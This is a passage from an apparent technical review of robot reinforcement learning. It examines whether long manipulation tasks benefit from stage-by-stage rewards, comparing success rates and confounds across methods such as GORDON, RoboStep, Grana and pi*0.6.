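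In a long task, the first term rises in steps, because the arrangement changes little while the robot reaches for something and a lot when a lid opens. GORDON cuts each demonstration where the slope of the reward changes sharply, and the number of cuts determines the number of stages. Protopapa and colleagues show the reward over time for three tasks. In all three, the cuts fell close to the stage endings recorded by the simulator, so a single reward contained enough information to find the stages. GORDON then trains a new network, reward and policy for each segment and runs the policies in order.

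The table compares GORDON with rewards the researchers wrote by hand using the simulator's exact state. The first column of figures is the average success rate over four long tasks. The other columns are for PutShoesInBox, where success at a stage requires success at all earlier stages.

| Method | Four tasks (%) | Box opened (%) | First shoe placed (%) | Second shoe placed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
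| One hand-written reward, one policy | 0.0 | 96.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hand-written reward and policy for each stage | 49.0 | 99.4 | 73.8 | 68.7 |
| GORDON | 74.4 | 96.0 | 88.7 | 81.5 |

XIRL and GraphIRL, two earlier methods that learn a single reward from demonstrations, also never completed a long task. With one hand-written reward, the robot opened the box almost every time but never placed a shoe. Poor coverage is a less likely explanation here than on the container-emptying task, where the same kind of policy completed the first stage in only 20% of trials. The reward may have given poor guidance once the box was open, or the policy may have had too little time left.

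GORDON and the hand-written stage rewards both split the task, so GORDON's lead, 74.4% against 49.0%, isn't evidence for or against splitting. On PutShoesInBox, the lead may even be due to one failed training run with the hand-written rewards. For each shoe taken separately, the policies trained with those rewards succeeded 80.0% of the time, with a standard deviation of 44.7 points over five runs, which is exactly what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give. If the same run failed on both shoes, the other four completed the whole task about 86% of the time, slightly more often than GORDON.

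### What changed along with GORDON's rewards

The jump from 0% to 49.0% came with splitting the reward, but each stage also had its own policy. Protopapa and colleagues gave all policies the same training budget. If this means that each policy got the full budget, the three policies together had three times as much training as a single policy.

The starting states also changed, because each stage's policy trained from slight variations of the states where the previous stage was likely to end. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, starting from demonstrated states sped up learning even though the kind of reward stayed the same. Between stages, a motion planner moved the arm to the position where the next policy had learned to start, which removed part of the handover problem.

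The completion bonus also made a large difference. Without it, GORDON's success rate on the whole task fell from 81.5% to 0%. The policy for opening the box still succeeded 86.4% of the time, but the policies for the two shoes succeeded 2.5% and 0% of the time. With a bonus from the simulator but no distance term, the success rates on the three stages were 98.8%, 75.0% and 0%. Both the bonus and the distance term were therefore necessary here. A global reward could also include the same bonus after every stage.

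Two of the four conditions are missing. In one, a single policy would receive the stage rewards and the current stage. In the other, separate policies would all train on the full-task reward, with the same starting states and motion planning. If the second condition reached about 49% with the hand-written reward, the stage rewards would explain little of the gain. Protopapa and colleagues also do not report testing GORDON's own full-task reward with a single policy on the long tasks.

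The comparison with RoboHorizon, which uses a language model to divide tasks and write rewards, is weaker still. RoboHorizon uses a different learning algorithm, and its 39.1% average comes from published results on a different simulator, RLBench. When Protopapa and colleagues ran one short task in both simulators, their learner reached 100% in each but needed 900,000 steps in RLBench and 150,000 in the version used for GORDON.

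### One policy with and without switching rewards

Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026) come closer to a fair test in *RoboStep*, although their rewards do not come from demonstrations. A language model divides each task into steps and writes a reward for each step as a short program. The researchers train a single policy either with only the current step's reward active or with all the rewards active throughout. They also vary whether the policy receives the number of the current step. The table shows average success rates over three benchmarks, with 18 tasks in all.

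| Reward | Policy receives the step (%) | Policy does not (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Switches with the step | 67.8 | 46.9 |
| All steps' rewards active | 42.8 | 40.2 |

Giving the policy the step number adds 2.6 percentage points over the version with neither change, switching the reward adds 6.7, and doing both adds 27.6. This would be expected if a switching reward is hard to learn from without the step number. On the ten tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, switching reduced success from 53.0% to 46.4% when the policy did not receive the step number, but raised it from 62.9% to 92.2% when it did.

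The difference between 67.8% and 42.8% is the best available estimate of what switching the reward contributes to a policy that knows the stage. However, only the switching version gives a bonus at the end of each step. These bonuses can be large. In the program for pushing an object with a stick, they rise from 16 for the first step to 320 for the last. The other rewards are mostly changes in a progress score, which largely cancel over an episode, as in potential-based shaping. Without the bonuses, there may be little reward for finishing, and GORDON's results make this a serious concern.

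Adding up all the steps' rewards is also a crude way to make a global reward, because the sum can keep rewarding the robot for approaching the stick when the robot should be pushing with it. In a larger test on 75 tasks, the switching rewards achieved 58.8% when the simulator decided whether a step was complete, while the benchmarks' own rewards achieved 67.0%. Some of the benchmarks' rewards may have stages built in, but they show that a careful designer can do better than the language model's switching rewards. Five models that estimate overall progress from images achieved only 4–12%, but they lacked the exact object positions that the switching rewards used, so their low scores are weak evidence against global rewards.

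The same experiments show that a long task does not require a separate policy for each stage. Zhang and colleagues trained one policy to move an object to ten places in succession, which takes 30 steps, and it completed the sequence in 94% of trials. A version that lacked the step number, the switching between steps, and the bonuses succeeded in all 256 trials with one move but in none with two. That version still changed its target after each move, so its reward was partly local, and a global reward alone cannot explain its failure.

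Giving the policy the step number can improve its performance even when the reward stays the same. In four tasks on a real robot, Zhang and colleagues removed the step number from the policy's inputs but kept the same switching reward in training. Successes fell from 30 of 120 trials to 20. In a simulated test with policies that used camera images, however, removing it made almost no difference (37.2% and 37.1%).

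### Comparisons of how well a reward tracks progress

Splitting may also make progress easier to estimate. In *Grana*, Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) adapted the same vision-language model in two ways, using recordings of a robot assembling a model airplane in nine stages. One version predicted progress through the whole task directly. The other chose the current stage from a list, predicted progress within it, and added credit for earlier stages.

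With 15 labelled recordings, the typical error was 0.46 of a stage for the direct version and 0.38 for the version with stages. With 100 recordings, the errors were 0.36 and 0.31. The benefit of using stages was larger for GPT-6, a general-purpose model with no training on the task. Working stage by stage reduced its error on assembling a toy car from 1.58 stages to 0.52.

This comparison is well matched, but it measures prediction error, not a robot's success. The correct answers also come from the same rule, which adds equal credit for each stage and so may favor the version with stages. In Cao and colleagues' other tests, more accurate scores tended to go with better policies, but each policy had only 12 to 20 trials.

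In an experiment with RoboLongR, however, learning to recognise stages was not enough to improve on a method without them. Chen and colleagues built a variant of RoboLongR's reward model, replacing training on reordered segments with training to predict the current stage, with a penalty if the prediction went backwards. On the 18 simulated tasks, policies trained with this variant succeeded 20.1% of the time, compared with 22.6% for ReWiND, which has no stages. Both had the same demonstrations, initial policies and amount of practice. The variant still produced one progress score for the whole task, so the experiment did not test whether separate stage rewards would help.

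### Long tasks with a single value model

Robots already perform long tasks without staged rewards, which is the strongest evidence that a reward need not have stages. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reward for every task: −1 for each step, 0 for a successful ending and a large penalty for a failed one. A single model learns to predict the resulting value, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps remaining. Training labels an action as positive if it improves on this prediction by enough, and the robot then runs its policy conditioned on the positive label.

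The robot made double espressos with a time limit of 200 seconds, assembled and labelled cardboard boxes with a limit of 600 seconds, and folded laundry. Its success rate was above 90% on every task except folding a wide variety of clothes. On that task and on espresso, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with a policy trained only on demonstrations. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. In a stricter test of folding one T-shirt with the collar facing up, it reached a 97% success rate after two rounds of 600 attempts, with no human corrections.

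The reward and the value model have no explicit stages, but the policy does. Before it acts, it writes a short description of the next subtask, such as "pick up the coffee cup", and its actions depend on that description. People also judged whether attempts had succeeded and, in most of the tasks, corrected some of them. The results therefore show that one reward can be enough for a powerful policy that tracks the stages itself, but Amin and colleagues did not test whether stage rewards would have worked better.

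Other systems estimate relative rather than absolute progress. *ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimates relative advantage, meaning how much progress a stretch of behaviour makes or loses, and uses it to give better actions more weight in training. Its robot successfully folded a towel in 99.4% of trials. *RARM* (2026) rewards the robot by comparing its progress with a single successful demonstration. It had the best overall success rates of the methods tested across nine simulated and four real tasks, with especially large gains on long tasks such as folding cloth.

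Yu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *$\chi_{0}$*, tried to improve on the approach of Amin and colleagues by adding stages. They compared their own version of the single value model with a model that receives hand-labelled stages, on flattening, folding and sorting clothes. The model with stages gave a steadier signal and led to better policies, with fewer repeated attempts on the longer task.

However, this model also predicts the gain between two images directly, whereas the other model subtracts one predicted value from another. If the errors in those two predictions are independent and equally large, the difference has twice the error variance of either prediction, so direct prediction could give a steadier signal even without stages. But Yu and colleagues conclude that direct prediction needs stage labels to be reliable, which would mean the stages contribute to the improvement.

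### Does memory make explicit stages unnecessary?

In principle, a reward model that retains all the relevant history does not need stage labels, because that history shows what the robot has done, but models may not learn to use it this way. *ProgressCompass* (2026) tested five progress models with and without information about the current step. Providing this information reduced their error by about four fifths. Without it, a model gave almost the same score to each of eight presses of a button, although every press was further progress. Error also fell, but by far less, when the models had to determine where each step ended.

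Adding memory to a network may not be enough if the training data rarely require the network to use it. RoboLongR's recurrent memory gave it only a slight lead over ReWiND when it was trained without reordered segments. Training with them widened the lead, which is the best evidence here that memory can replace explicit stages in a reward. However, RoboLongR's success rate was still low, and other parts of its training used stage labels.

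Stage labels can also help a model learn what to remember. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) describes a model that estimates progress from images and a recurrent memory without being told the stage, though people still have to label stages and mistakes in its training data. A survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), recommends that future models keep a compact record of which subgoals are complete, pending or no longer valid. This memory would also be an explicit list of stages.

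One advantage of an explicit record is that another system can correct it. Zhang and colleagues disturbed a simulated robot during four tasks, for example by returning a cube it had grasped to the table. When the step number stayed the same, the robot recovered in 3 of 200 trials. When a vision-language model compared images from before and after the disturbance and moved the step number back, the same policy recovered in 152. With the correct step from the simulator, it recovered in 153.

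Errors in the record can also cause failures. In another test by Zhang and colleagues, success fell from 94.0% to 21.8% when 30% of the checks on unfinished steps wrongly marked them complete. When the checks missed 30% of completed steps, success fell only to 66.0%, because a later check could still detect them. The recovery test did not include a policy trained without a step number. Such a policy might have detected that the cube was back on the table and picked it up again.
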